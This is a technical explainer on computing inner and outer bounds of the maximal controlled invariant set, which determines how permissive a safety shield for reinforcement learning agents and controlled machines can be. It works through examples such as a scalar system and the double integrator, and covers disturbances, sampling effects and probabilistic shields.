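# Bounding the largest safe set from inside and outside to see how much more a shield could permit

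## Shields and the largest set in which a system can be kept safe

A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, is a component between an agent and the machine it controls. It checks each action the agent proposes, passes the action on if the machine can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes another. The agent may be a human operator, a hand-written controller or, in much recent work, a program trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program learns by trial and error, so it will try bad actions during training.

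How much freedom a shield can leave the agent depends on the maximal controlled invariant (MCI) set, the largest set of states within which some choice of actions keeps the machine safe forever. A shield built on a smaller set blocks some harmless actions, while one built on a larger set can allow actions that make an eventual safety failure unavoidable. For most systems of practical interest, nobody can compute the MCI set exactly, but engineers can bound it with one set that provably lies inside it and another that provably contains it. The gap between these two sets limits how much more a better shield could permit.

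*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. The replacement can be as simple as a fixed braking command. With either kind, the designer has to decide which actions to allow in each state, and that decision determines how permissive the shield is. Usage of the terms "shield" and "safety filter" varies. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "shield" for components computed on a finite-state abstraction and "safety filter" for those defined on the original, often continuous, states, although the reasoning is the same for both.

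### Why "not yet in violation" is not enough

A car travelling at 50 km/h, three metres from a wall, has not yet broken the rule "do not touch the wall". However, it needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so a crash is certain. No action a shield takes at this point can prevent the crash. The shield had to intervene some nine metres earlier.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, distinguish the constraint set from a safe set. The constraint set contains the states that count as acceptable right now, while a safe set contains states from which the system can remain acceptable at all future times. They give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone is in the constraint set but not in any safe set.

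The difference is easy to see when there are only finitely many states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid, with buildings in some cells and a southwest wind. Cells with a collision are unsafe. One cell next to a building is called "dangerous" because the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. An algorithm finds all such cells by working backwards from the collisions. It adds every state from which the environment can force the drone into the set collected so far, and repeats until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region, a term from game theory. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, because the shield gives no protection against reaching a state that the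 model wrongly marks as harmless.

### Controlled invariance

Cars and drones do not move on grids, so the same idea needs a continuous version. The state x contains positions, speeds and whatever else one needs to predict the machine's behaviour. The input u comes from the set U of admissible inputs, which usually reflects the limits of the motors. In discrete time, the next state is x⁺ = f(x, u). The constraint set is X.

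A set S inside X is controlled invariant if for every state x in S there is at least one input u in U, which may depend on x, with f(x, u) in S. A system that starts in S can then stay there by applying such an input at every step.

Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*, define the MCI set as the set of starting states from which some infinite sequence of admissible inputs keeps the state in X at every step. Every controlled invariant set consists of such states, as the pick-again argument shows. If a state has such a trajectory, so does the next state along it, because the rest of the trajectory also stays in X. The states with this property therefore form a controlled invariant set, and it contains every other controlled invariant set.

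A shorter argument, which Rungger and Tabuada (2016) give in a footnote to *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, also shows that a largest set exists. It relies on the fact that unions of controlled invariant sets are controlled invariant. If x lies in such a union, it lies in at least one of the sets, and some input keeps the next state in that set and hence in the union. The union of all controlled invariant subsets of X is therefore itself a controlled invariant subset of X, and it contains all the others. Intersections of controlled invariant sets need not be controlled invariant. If state a has two inputs, one leading to b and the other to c, and the system can stay at either b or c once there, then {a, b} and {a, c} are both controlled invariant, but their intersection {a} is not.

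This argument does not guarantee that the MCI set is large enough to be useful. The empty set counts as controlled invariant, so the MCI set may be empty for a badly designed system, in which case no shield exists.

Real machines also face wind, worn motors and modelling error. These are usually modelled as a disturbance w from a bounded set W, so that x⁺ = f(x, u, w). Each state in S must then have an input that keeps the next state in S for every w in W. By the same argument as before, the union of all such sets also has this property, and it is called the robust MCI set. If W includes the case of no disturbance, the robust set is never larger than the ordinary one.

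### Two systems with exact answers

Two small systems allow exact answers, and they make good yardsticks for methods that only approximate.

Example A is the one-state system x⁺ = 2x + u, with |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1. Its MCI set is [−1, 1]. From any x in that interval, the input u = −x gives x⁺ = x, so the state can stay there forever. Above 1, the input is too weak to hold the state. If x = 1 + e with e > 0, even the strongest correction, u = −1, gives x⁺ = 1 + 2e, so the excess over 1 at least doubles each step until the state passes 2. By symmetry, the same happens below −1. A violation is therefore unavoidable from half of X, but it can take several steps. From x = 1.01, the best possible inputs delay it until the seventh step.

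Example B is a point mass on a line, which engineers call the double integrator. Its position is x₁, its speed is x₂, and the input u is its acceleration, so x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u, where the prime means rate of change. Both position and speed must stay between −1 and 1, and |u| ≤ 1. The mass is like a trolley that moves between two walls with a speed limit. The system runs in continuous time, so the definition of the MCI set refers to the state at every later moment instead of the next state, but its meaning is the same. Korda and colleagues use this system as a test case and compare their bounds with a numerical approximation of the true set. The true set also has a closed form, which follows from the braking distance.

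Suppose the trolley moves right at speed x₂ > 0. Under full braking, u = −1, it stops after a time x₂ and a distance x₂²/2. No admissible input stops it sooner, since after a time t its speed is at least x₂ − t. So it can avoid the right wall only if

x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂²/2.

If this holds, the trolley can stop before the wall and rest there with u = 0, so the condition is also sufficient. For x₂ < 0, the mirror condition is x₁ ≥ −1 + x₂²/2. From the state (0.9, 0.8), the trolley needs 0.32 units to stop but has only 0.1, so it will hit the wall at a speed of about 0.66 even at full braking.

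Each condition cuts a curved sliver from a corner of the square. The area of one sliver is the integral of x₂²/2 from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, so the MCI set has area 4 − 2/6 = 11/3, about 92 per cent of X. In example A, the doomed states made up half of X. The share of states that must be excluded for safety depends heavily on how strong the inputs are relative to the dynamics.

### Which actions a set permits

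A shield needs more than a set of states. It needs to know which actions to allow. In discrete time, each set S gives rise to a permitted-action map:

C_S(x) = {u in U : f(x, u) in S}.

If S is controlled invariant, every state in S has at least one input that puts the next state in S. A shield that allows all such inputs and no others therefore keeps the system in S forever.

The map grows with the set. If S lies inside T, any input that lands in S also lands in T, so C_S(x) lies inside C_T(x) for every x. Now take an inner bound, meaning a controlled invariant set, which must lie in the MCI set, and an outer bound, meaning a set proved to contain the MCI set. Then at every state

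C_inner(x) ⊆ C_MCI(x) ⊆ C_outer(x).

Example A illustrates the chain with an inner bound of [−0.5, 0.5] and an outer bound of [−1.5, 1.5]. The inner bound is controlled invariant because the same input as before holds the state still. The outer bound contains the MCI set because from any state beyond 1.5 in magnitude, the next state is beyond 2 in magnitude, whatever the input.

| State x | Inner bound [−0.5, 0.5] | MCI set [−1, 1] | Outer bound [−1.5, 1.5] |
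|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0.5 |
| 1 | none | only −1 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 1.25 | none | none | only −1 |

At x = 0.5, the inner bound forbids u = −0.25, which would have been harmless. The outer bound allows u = 0.5, which makes failure unavoidable. That input moves the state to 1.5, where the outer bound permits no input, and the state then moves to at least 2 and then to at least 3. The crudest outer bound is X itself, and a shield built on X checks only whether the next state is acceptable. At x = 0.5 it would allow every input in U, including u = 1, which moves the state to the edge of X at 2.

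The middle column is a limit for every method. Suppose some controller keeps the state in X forever and at some point applies u in state x. The next state starts a trajectory that never leaves X, so it belongs to the MCI set, and u belongs to C_MCI(x). Rungger and Tabuada state that, for linear systems with disturbances, any feedback rule that enforces the constraints chooses its inputs from C_MCI. Oh and colleagues give the counterpart for random transitions, where an action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in the MCI set.

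The shield built on C_MCI is therefore the least restrictive one. Hsu and colleagues also call it the perfect safety filter. Oh and colleagues define it by two conditions. The shield always outputs a permitted action, and it leaves the agent's proposed action unchanged if that action was already permitted. They prove that an agent trained with such a shield can still approach the best safe long-run return. The conditions do not determine which permitted action should replace a forbidden one, so many shields meet them, and some will serve the agent's task better than others.

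The least restrictive shield works differently in continuous time, because an instant of bad input does no harm in the interior of the set. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) gives the standard form, which passes every input while the state is inside the set and overrides at the boundary. On the curved edge in example B, the shield must brake fully (u = −1), because the spare distance, 1 − x₁ − x₂²/2, changes at the rate −x₂(1 + u), which is negative for every other input. On the flat edge, where x₂ = 1, any u ≤ 0 is safe. Using a smaller set mostly makes the override come earlier. Hsu and colleagues warn that the on-off overrides can make the machine chatter along the boundary if the agent keeps pushing outwards.

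Some shields don't represent their safe set explicitly. They simulate or plan a backup manoeuvre after the proposed action and allow the action if the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe. The states they accept must still lie in the MCI set. In example B, suppose the backup is full braking and the known safe states are those at rest. If the shield looks ahead by 0.5 time units, it accepts only speeds up to 0.5, and the accepted states cover an area of about 1.96. With a look-ahead of 1, it accepts the whole MCI set, which has area 11/3, because braking to rest from any allowed speed takes at most 1 time unit.

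### Why engineers settle for bounds

For these two systems a few lines of algebra were enough. That is unusual, and there are several separate reasons.

The best-known difficulty in computing the largest safe set is the amount of computation required. The general method computes a value for every point of a grid over the state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) still lists this exponential growth as a drawback of approximating the largest safe set on a grid.

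Even in low dimensions, the MCI set can be hard to compute exactly. For linear systems, the textbook procedure shrinks X step by step towards the MCI set, but in general it does not reach it in finitely many steps. For nonlinear systems, the set may have no finite description. Korda and colleagues give the example of the recurrence z⁺ = z² + c, where z is a complex number, so the system has two state variables and no input. If X is a large enough disc, the MCI set is the filled Julia set, whose boundary is in general a fractal.

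One way out is to approximate the set and hope the errors are small. Oh and colleagues tried this on simulated driving tasks with more than 40 observed quantities, too many for a grid, by training a neural network to judge which states were safe. That shield reduced violations but did not eliminate them, because the network sometimes judged unsafe states to be safe. A second shield used the same learned fallback but allowed an action only if a simulated run ended in a known safe state, such as a standstill. It recorded no violations in either task over five training runs. The second shield was not necessarily closer to the MCI set, but all its errors were on the restrictive side.

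An inner bound can err only by leaving out states that could be kept safe. Because it is controlled invariant, it comes with a working shield, in which every state has a permitted action and every permitted action is safe. Finding an inner bound is rarely hard, but finding one large enough to be useful takes effort. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot at rest among fixed obstacles can stay safe by never moving, but that customers may then return it because it does nothing. In example B, the states at rest form an inner bound of this kind. It has zero area, and the only way to stay in it is to apply u = 0.

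An outer bound does not provide a shield, as example A showed with the value 1.5. Korda and colleagues concede that their outer sets are not invariant, but defend them as a way to learn what the control system cannot do. No shield can keep the system safe from a state outside the bound, so every correct shield must block any action that leads to one. If a machine has to start or work in such a state, it needs a stronger motor, a lower speed limit or a different task, because more computing time on the shield would not help.

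The undecided states are those between the two bounds. In example A, with the sets from the table, these are the states with 0.5 < |x| ≤ 1.5. The system can be kept safe starting from those with |x| ≤ 1 but not from the others, though someone with only the two bounds could not tell which are which.

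## Making sure both bounds describe the same problem

In example A, the inner and outer intervals bracketed the MCI set because both described the same system, with the same inputs and constraints. On a real project, the two bounds often come from different programs with their own assumptions about wind, timing and modelling error. Where those assumptions differ, the mismatch causes part of the gap, and improving the shield can't close that part. Some mismatches are worse because they leave part of the safe set outside the supposed outer bound.

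### Disturbances and constraints

Suppose a disturbance can push the state of example A by up to 0.2 in either direction at each step, so that x⁺ = 2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.2. The robust MCI set is then [−0.8, 0.8]. At x = 0.8, the strongest correction, u = −1, gives 0.6 + w, which is at most 0.8, and states nearer to zero are easier to hold. At x = 0.8 + e, the same correction combined with a push of 0.2 gives 0.8 + 2e, so the excess doubles at each step, as it did above 1 without the disturbance.

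An engineer who has found this set exactly, but compares it with the disturbance-free outer bound [−1, 1], will see a gap that makes up a fifth of the outer bound. A better shield could not make any of this gap safe, because from every state in it a run of bad pushes can force the system out of X whatever the shield does. Ignoring the disturbance also overstates which actions a shield could permit. Rungger and Tabuada define the permitted-action map for a disturbed linear system so that the next state must lie in the robust MCI set for every w in W. In example A, this rules out many inputs that the disturbance-free map allows.

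| State x | Permitted inputs with \|w\| ≤ 0.2 | Permitted inputs without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 to −0.4 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.8 | only −1 | −1 to −0.6 |
| 0.9 | none | −1 to −0.8 |

The disturbance-free outer bound is loose here but still valid, because a controller that can handle every w in W can also handle w = 0. This argument requires W to contain zero. Suppose w always lies between 0.1 and 0.3, like a steady wind. The robust MCI set is then [−1.1, 0.7], because the disturbance pushes negative states toward zero, and the disturbance-free bound [−1, 1] does not contain it.

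The opposite mix-up, using the disturbance-free set [−1, 1] to shield the disturbed system, is dangerous because the shield may let the state reach 1. A disturbance of 0.2 then sends the state to 1.2 even under full correction, and from there it will leave X even with no further disturbance.

The assumed size of the disturbance also matters. If |w| ≤ d, the robust set is [−(1 − d), 1 − d] for d up to 0.5. For larger d it is empty, because the possible next states then span more than the interval's width. An engineer who overestimates d may get matching inner and outer bounds and still have a shield that blocks actions the real machine could take safely.

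Two bounds can also differ in their constraint sets. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues study robots that discover obstacles as they move. Their shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe. An outer bound computed from a complete map would contain many states that this shield has to reject, so the gap between the bounds would mostly reflect the robot's limited sensor range.

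### Sampled and continuous control

A shield on a digital computer reads the state at regular intervals and holds the input constant in between. The standard continuous-time shield overrides only at the boundary of the safe set, so it would need the state at every moment and the ability to change the input at any moment. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013) point out in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems* that nobody can implement this in practice.

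A controller that can change its input at any time can also hold it, so requiring it to hold inputs can only shrink the safe set. A continuous-time outer bound therefore remains valid for sampled control, though it may be loose, by an amount that depends on the system. In example B, holding each input for up to 1 time unit removes no states from the safe set, because a trolley that brakes for longer than necessary just rolls back from the wall. But holding does restrict which actions a shield can allow. At position 0 and speed 0.9, a continuous-time shield can allow u = 1 and override it 0.1 time units later, when the speed reaches 1, but a shield that holds its inputs for 0.5 time units can allow at most u = 0.2.

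Mitchell and colleagues altered the double integrator so that the direction a given input pushes reverses every half unit along the track. An input that brakes the mass may start to accelerate it before the next sample. They compared continuous control with hold times of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and found that the system became harder to control as the hold time grew.

Many programs check the constraints only at the sampling instants, so the set they compute can be too large. In example B with a hold time of 1, suppose the trolley is at the right wall, moving into it at speed 0.5. Under full braking, it is back at the wall 1 time unit later, moving away, so the check passes even though the trolley went 0.125 units through the wall in between.

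Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, found the same effect in a double integrator whose position, speed and input all had limits of ±10. The MCI set for a step of 1.5 contained the one for a step of 0.5, as if slower reactions made the system safer. They then applied inputs that were safe for the slower model to the continuous system, which broke its constraints between samples. If the discrete model is exact at the sampling instants, its MCI set is a valid outer bound for a controller with the same hold time. It is not an inner bound, and it may not be an outer bound for a controller that reacts faster.

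To make different reaction times comparable, Schutz and colleagues use a fast clock for the constraints and a slower one for the inputs. The controller may change its input only every M ticks, but the state must satisfy the constraints at every tick. The largest sets with this property shrink or stay the same as M increases.

An inner bound for sampled control must also cover the time between samples. One common tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is nonnegative on the safe set, paired with a condition on the input that stops h from falling below zero. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a system with held inputs stays in a slightly larger set, provided the error from holding is small enough. This gives an inner bound only if the larger set still fits inside X. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*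 (2024) instead limits how much h may change from one sampling instant to the next, with a margin that keeps the system safe at all times.

Mitchell and colleagues compute their sampled-data sets by working backwards, one hold period at a time. They prove that this gives an inner bound, but the bound can be too small even with exact arithmetic. The recursion requires the state to stay inside the previously computed set throughout each period, although the state only needs to be there at the sampling instants and in X between them. In their example, the state moves down a Y-shaped corridor at constant speed, and the input controls only its sideways motion. Some starting points in the arms are safe because a sampling instant falls just as the state reaches the junction, so the controller can switch from following the arm to following the leg. The recursion discards those points. This part of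 the gap between the bounds is real, and a better algorithm could close it.

### Approximate dynamics

Some methods for computing bounds accept only polynomial dynamics, so engineers often replace sines and cosines with a Taylor expansion, as Korda and colleagues did for a jointed pendulum called the acrobot. The resulting outer bound applies to the polynomial system, so it may exclude states from which the real system is safe.

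Consider the system x⁺ = x + sin x + u, with |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1 as in example A. The input u = −sin x holds any state still, so the MCI set is all of X. The first-order Taylor expansion replaces sin x with x, which gives example A, whose MCI set is [−1, 1]. An engineer who treats [−1, 1] as an outer bound for the original system will wrongly conclude that the other half of X can't be kept safe.

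A bound on the error fixes this, but the two calculations must use it in opposite ways. Schutz and colleagues treat modelling and discretization errors as a disturbance that the controller must withstand, which is right for an inner bound. For an outer bound, the error must be treated as an extra input that helps the controller, so that the calculation rules out a state only if no value of the error could make it safe.

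In the sine example, the error sin x − x has size at most 1.1 on X. Adding this to the input gives the controller a total of 2.1, enough to hold any state in X still, so the corrected outer bound is X itself. For the inner bound, a smaller region works better. When |x| ≤ 0.88, the error is at most 0.11, and full correction from 0.88 leads to at most 0.87, so [−0.88, 0.88] is an inner bound. The remaining gap between the bounds comes from approximating sin x by x. With the third-order expansion, x − x³/6, the error on X is below 0.25, which is small enough for the inner bound to be all of X.

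### Shields computed on a grid

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that divides the state space into rectangular cells, treats each cell as one state of a finite system, and computes the most permissive shield for that system. In each real state, the shield allows the same actions as for the cell containing that state. The theorem guarantees that the real system is safe, but not that the shield is the most permissive one for it. Corsi and colleagues give the same warning about their grid-based shields, which are maximally permissive only with respect to the grid. A finer grid reduces the loss of permissiveness, but the shield takes longer to compute.

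In Example A, a grid with cells of width 0.4 loses some safe states. The cell from 0.8 to 1.2 contains doomed states such as 1.1, so the shield must reject all of it. The largest safe set on this grid runs from −0.8 to 0.8. That is the same interval as for the disturbed system, but here a finer grid can recover the lost states. With cells of width 0.2, the safe set includes all but one endpoint of the interval from −1 to 1.

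The finer grid still blocks some safe actions. At x = 0.5, the true MCI set permits inputs from −1 to 0. The coarse grid permits only −1 to −0.8 and the finer grid −1 to −0.2, because each input must be safe for the whole cell. So a shield can have almost exactly the right set of states and still block safe actions.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives an extreme case, a harmonic oscillator whose state circles the origin. The system has no input to choose and is safe as it stands. Yet with cells of width 1, no safe strategy exists on the grid, partly because the circular paths cut across the rectangular cells. An engineer who mistook this result for an outer bound would wrongly conclude that no shield was possible.

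### Safety with a permitted level of risk

So far, safety has meant that the state never leaves X, and the MCI set has settled which actions the least restrictive shield permits.

Some systems cannot meet a requirement this strict. If the disturbance in example A follows a normal distribution, it can be large enough at any step to push the state out of X, and the state will eventually leave X with probability 1. A designer may then limit the risk of failure over a finite period or a task that ends.

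In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that with a limit on the probability of failure, there is in general no single most permissive safe shield. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a system in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Their example begins with a random move to one of two states, "left" or "right", each with probability 0.5. In either state the agent can take a careful action, which avoids failure, or a risky one, which always leads to failure. The permitted probability of failure is 0.5.

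An agent that takes the risky action only on the left is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only on the right, but an agent that takes it in both states is certain to fail. When an agent proposes the risky action on the left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the risky action in both states, it lets through the agent that is certain to fail. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with an acceptable agent. Controlled invariant sets can be merged without losing safety, but combining the permissions of two safe shields can double the risk in this example.

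Heck and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and they call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that saturated shields always exist. The example has infinitely many, one for each p between 0 and 1. Each allows the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, which keeps the total risk at or below 0.5. Each also allows some policies that the others block.

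Two other shields give lower and upper bounds on what the saturated shields allow. The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on every branch it did not take. It is safe, and every saturated shield allows at least as much. The optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those branches. It allows every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones. In the example, the pessimistic shield blocks both risky actions, while the optimistic shield allows both and so permits a risk of 1. Everything the optimistic shield allows is also allowed by some saturated shield in some situation, but no safe shield can allow all of it. The gap between the pessimistic and optimistic shields therefore overstates what any one safe shield could gain.

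Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four MDPs with between 15 and about 87,000 states. In all four, some policy could avoid failure entirely. The classical shield kept the risk at zero. A heuristic called a δ-shield blocked actions that raised the risk too much in one step. The researchers also built shields from logs of the agent's choices, adding a choice only if the total risk stayed within the limit. The table gives the share of actions each shield allowed to an agent that ignored safety, with the resulting risk in brackets. The risk limit was 0.2.

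| Task | Classical shield | δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 2.0% (0) | 73.5% (0.125) | 96.8% (0.125) |
| Power management | 77.1% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 90.8% (0.097) |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 20.7% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 65.6% (0.200) |
| Drone delivery, larger | 16.0% (0) | 91.5% (0.139) | 74.3% (0.200) |

The δ-shield exceeded the risk limit in two tasks, while the shields built from logs always stayed within it. In the corridor, raising the risk limit from zero to 0.2 increased the share of allowed actions from 2.0 to 96.8 per cent. Comparing a zero-risk shield with an outer bound for a risk limit of 0.2 would therefore show a large gap, nearly all of it due to the difference in risk limits.

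The shields built from logs approach saturation only in the limit, and the order of the log affects which choices they allow. They can also interfere with an agent that needs no shield. In the smaller drone task, a cautious agent had a risk of 0.014 on its own, well below the risk limit of 0.2, yet the shield blocked 14.5 per cent of its choices.

A shield can do better if the agent declares its plans in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the shield a memory that holds a violation budget, the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected new budget must not exceed the current one. In the two-state example, the agent starts with 0.5. It may assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or any other pair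 that averages 0.5. In effect, it chooses one of the saturated shields before the random move.

Under mild assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield allows only safe policies and that, if it uses the exact minimum probabilities of failure, the agent loses no achievable return. If it uses upper bounds instead, the shield is still safe, but the agent may lose some return. For total returns between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where ε = g/(g + s), g is the largest overestimate of a failure probability, and s is the margin between the permitted risk and the bound at the starting state. For example, if g = 0.01 and s = 0.04, ε is 0.2.

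With a risk limit, a two-sided bound still has a clear meaning for starting states, because each has a smallest achievable risk. If a lower bound on that risk exceeds the limit, no shield can make the state acceptable. If an upper bound is within the limit, a safe shield exists, though there is still a choice about which actions it should allow.

There is no need to choose under almost-sure safety, where the permitted risk is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic and optimistic shields then both equal the classical one, so there is again a single most permissive shield. In a finite system, almost-sure safety depends only on which next states are possible. The safe set is therefore the robust MCI set, with W including every disturbance of positive probability, and the gap between an inner and an outer bound again limits what a better shield could permit.

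## Linear systems: iterating sets from both sides

An engineer can compute both bounds by repeating one operation on sets. The method works best for linear systems such as Example A, which have the form x⁺ = Fx + Gu + w, where F and G are fixed matrices. If the constraint sets are polytopes (bounded sets described by finitely many linear inequalities), every set in the calculation is also a polytope, and a computer can store it as a list of inequalities.

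### Shrinking from the outside

For any set S, let pre(S) be the states from which some admissible input puts the next state in S, whatever the disturbance. In 1972 the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas introduced the iteration

R₀ = X, Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X.

R₁ contains the states in X from which a controller can keep the next state in X. R₂ contains the states in X from which it can move the system into R₁ in one step, and so keep it in X for two steps. In general, Rᵢ contains exactly the states from which a controller can keep the system in X for i steps. A controller can do this for any i from a state in the MCI set, so every Rᵢ contains the MCI set. The engineer can therefore stop iterating after any step and have a valid outer bound.

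In example A, suppose the current set is [−r, r]. An input of size at most 1 can bring 2x into that interval if |2x| ≤ r + 1, so the next half-width is (r + 1)/2. Starting from 2, the half-widths are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625, and after i steps the set is [−(1 + 2⁻ⁱ), 1 + 2⁻ⁱ]. The sets converge to the MCI set [−1, 1] but never equal it, and none of them is controlled invariant. For example, from the edge of R₄, at 1.0625, full correction leads to 1.125, outside R₄.

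If two consecutive sets are equal, the iteration has found the MCI set exactly. With the tighter constraint |x| ≤ 0.9 in example A, this happens immediately, because the input can hold the system still at any state in X. Rungger and Tabuada give a broader condition for controllable systems, meaning those whose inputs could steer the state anywhere if there were no limits. A change of variables turns such a system into a standard form, a chain of delays driven by a new input. If there is no disturbance and the constraints in that form are finite unions of boxes, the iteration stops after finitely many steps.

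Example A doesn't qualify, even though its constraints are intervals. In the standard form its input is v = 2x + u, so the limit on u becomes |v − 2x| ≤ 1, which is a slanted band in the (x, v) plane rather than a box. Rungger and Tabuada note that the iteration generally doesn't stop when the constraints are polytopes with the origin in their interior, which is one of the most common settings.

The number of steps needed for a given accuracy depends on the dynamics. The system x⁺ = 1.1x + u with |u| ≤ 0.1 and |x| ≤ 2 has the same MCI set as example A, but each step divides the excess by only 1.1, so the iteration needs 30 steps to get as close as example A does in four. Fast sampling has this effect because the state changes little between samples.

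The iteration can also prove that no shield exists. If any Rᵢ is empty, so is the MCI set. In example A with a disturbance of up to 0.6, the half-widths are 2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the next set is empty. Five steps therefore show that no shield can handle this disturbance, so the designer needs a stronger input or a smaller disturbance.

### Growing from the inside

The same operation gives inner bounds if it starts from a small controlled invariant set instead of X. Without disturbances, the origin alone is often enough, since zero input holds the state there. After i iterations, the set contains the states that a controller can drive to the origin in i steps without violating a constraint. This is called the i-step null-controllable set.

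Each of these sets is controlled invariant, because every state in the new set has an input leading into the previous set, which the new set contains. In example A the half-width again goes from r to (r + 1)/2 at each step, but now it starts from 0, so after i steps the set is [−(1 − 2⁻ⁱ), 1 − 2⁻ⁱ].

| Steps | Inner half-width | Outer half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
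| 3 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1.0625 |

After four steps, only states with magnitudes between 0.9375 and 1.0625 are undecided, and each further step halves that range. The inner sets never include 1, because a controller can hold the state there but can't bring it back to zero. Rungger and Tabuada report that the inner sets come arbitrarily close to the whole MCI set when the system is controllable, has no disturbances, and has constraints that are polytopes around the origin.

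With a disturbance, the iteration can't start from the origin, because the disturbance pushes the state off it. It can start from any robust controlled invariant set. In example A with |w| ≤ 0.2, the interval [−0.2, 0.2] works, because the input u = −2x leaves only the disturbance in the next state. The inner half-widths are 0.2, 0.5, 0.65, 0.725 and 0.7625, while the shrinking iteration reaches 0.875 after four steps, so the two iterations bracket the true value of 0.8.

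Some starting sets never grow. One example is [−1, 1] for the system x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w with |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 0.25 and |w| ≤ 0.75. The robust MCI set is all of X, since the worst next state from 2 is 1.5. But the iteration stays at [−1, 1], because from any state outside the interval the disturbance can keep the next state outside too. If the iteration starts from [−1.1, 1.1], it reaches all of X in four steps.

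Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, give a sufficient condition for convergence when the starting set is closed, bounded and convex. If some later set contains the starting set in its interior, the sets converge exponentially to the robust MCI set. For polytopes, a linear program can check this condition. The sets may still converge if the condition fails. Earlier results of this kind covered only systems without disturbances.

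Liu and Ozay call the two directions "outside-in" and "inside-out". Neither iteration is certain to finish, but a shield can use the inside-out set whenever the computation stops.

### Stopping with a guarantee

The growing iteration needs a starting set, and there may be no obvious one for a system with disturbances or oddly shaped constraints. Rungger and Tabuada avoid this problem with two modified versions of the shrinking iteration, which start from X and stop after finitely many steps.

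The tightened version produces an inner bound. When it computes pre(Rᵢ), it adds an artificial disturbance of up to ρ in every coordinate, so the chosen input must take the system to a point at least ρ inside Rᵢ. It stops when Rᵢ extends beyond Rᵢ₊₁ by no more than ρ, and it returns Rᵢ₊₁. From any state in Rᵢ₊₁, some input leads to such a point, and if the sets are convex, that point must also lie in Rᵢ₊₁.

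In example A with ρ = 0.1, each step changes the half-width from r to (r + 0.9)/2. Starting at 2, it shrinks to 1.45, 1.175, 1.0375 and 0.96875. The last decrease, 0.06875, is the first below 0.1, so the algorithm returns [−0.96875, 0.96875]. At the edge of this interval, full correction leads to 0.9375, which is still inside the interval. With ρ = 0.01, the algorithm takes seven steps and returns a half-width of about 0.998.

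Rungger and Tabuada also prove that, for any tightening ε of the state and input limits, one can choose ρ so that the returned set contains every robust controlled invariant set of the tightened problem. This lower bound on the set's size can be quite conservative. In example A, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.2, which guarantees a half-width of only 0.8.

They also state the invariance result for non-convex sets, such as a region with obstacles cut out. These sets need more care because the stopping test widens Rᵢ₊₁ by ρ, which can close a narrow hole. The test can then pass even though some states in Rᵢ₊₁ can only move into the hole. For such sets it is safer to check directly that Rᵢ₊₁ lies inside pre(Rᵢ₊₁), which is the definition of controlled invariance.

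The relaxed version runs Bertsekas's iteration unchanged until Rᵢ extends beyond Rᵢ₊ₙ by no more than ε, where n is the number of state variables. In a controllable system, n steps of extra input can cancel an error of size ε. The extra input and the temporary deviation of the state are at most δ = cε, for a constant c that linear programs can compute in advance. The algorithm enlarges the last n sets to allow for these corrections and returns their union. This union contains the robust MCI set and is invariant if the limits on both state and input are loosened by δ.

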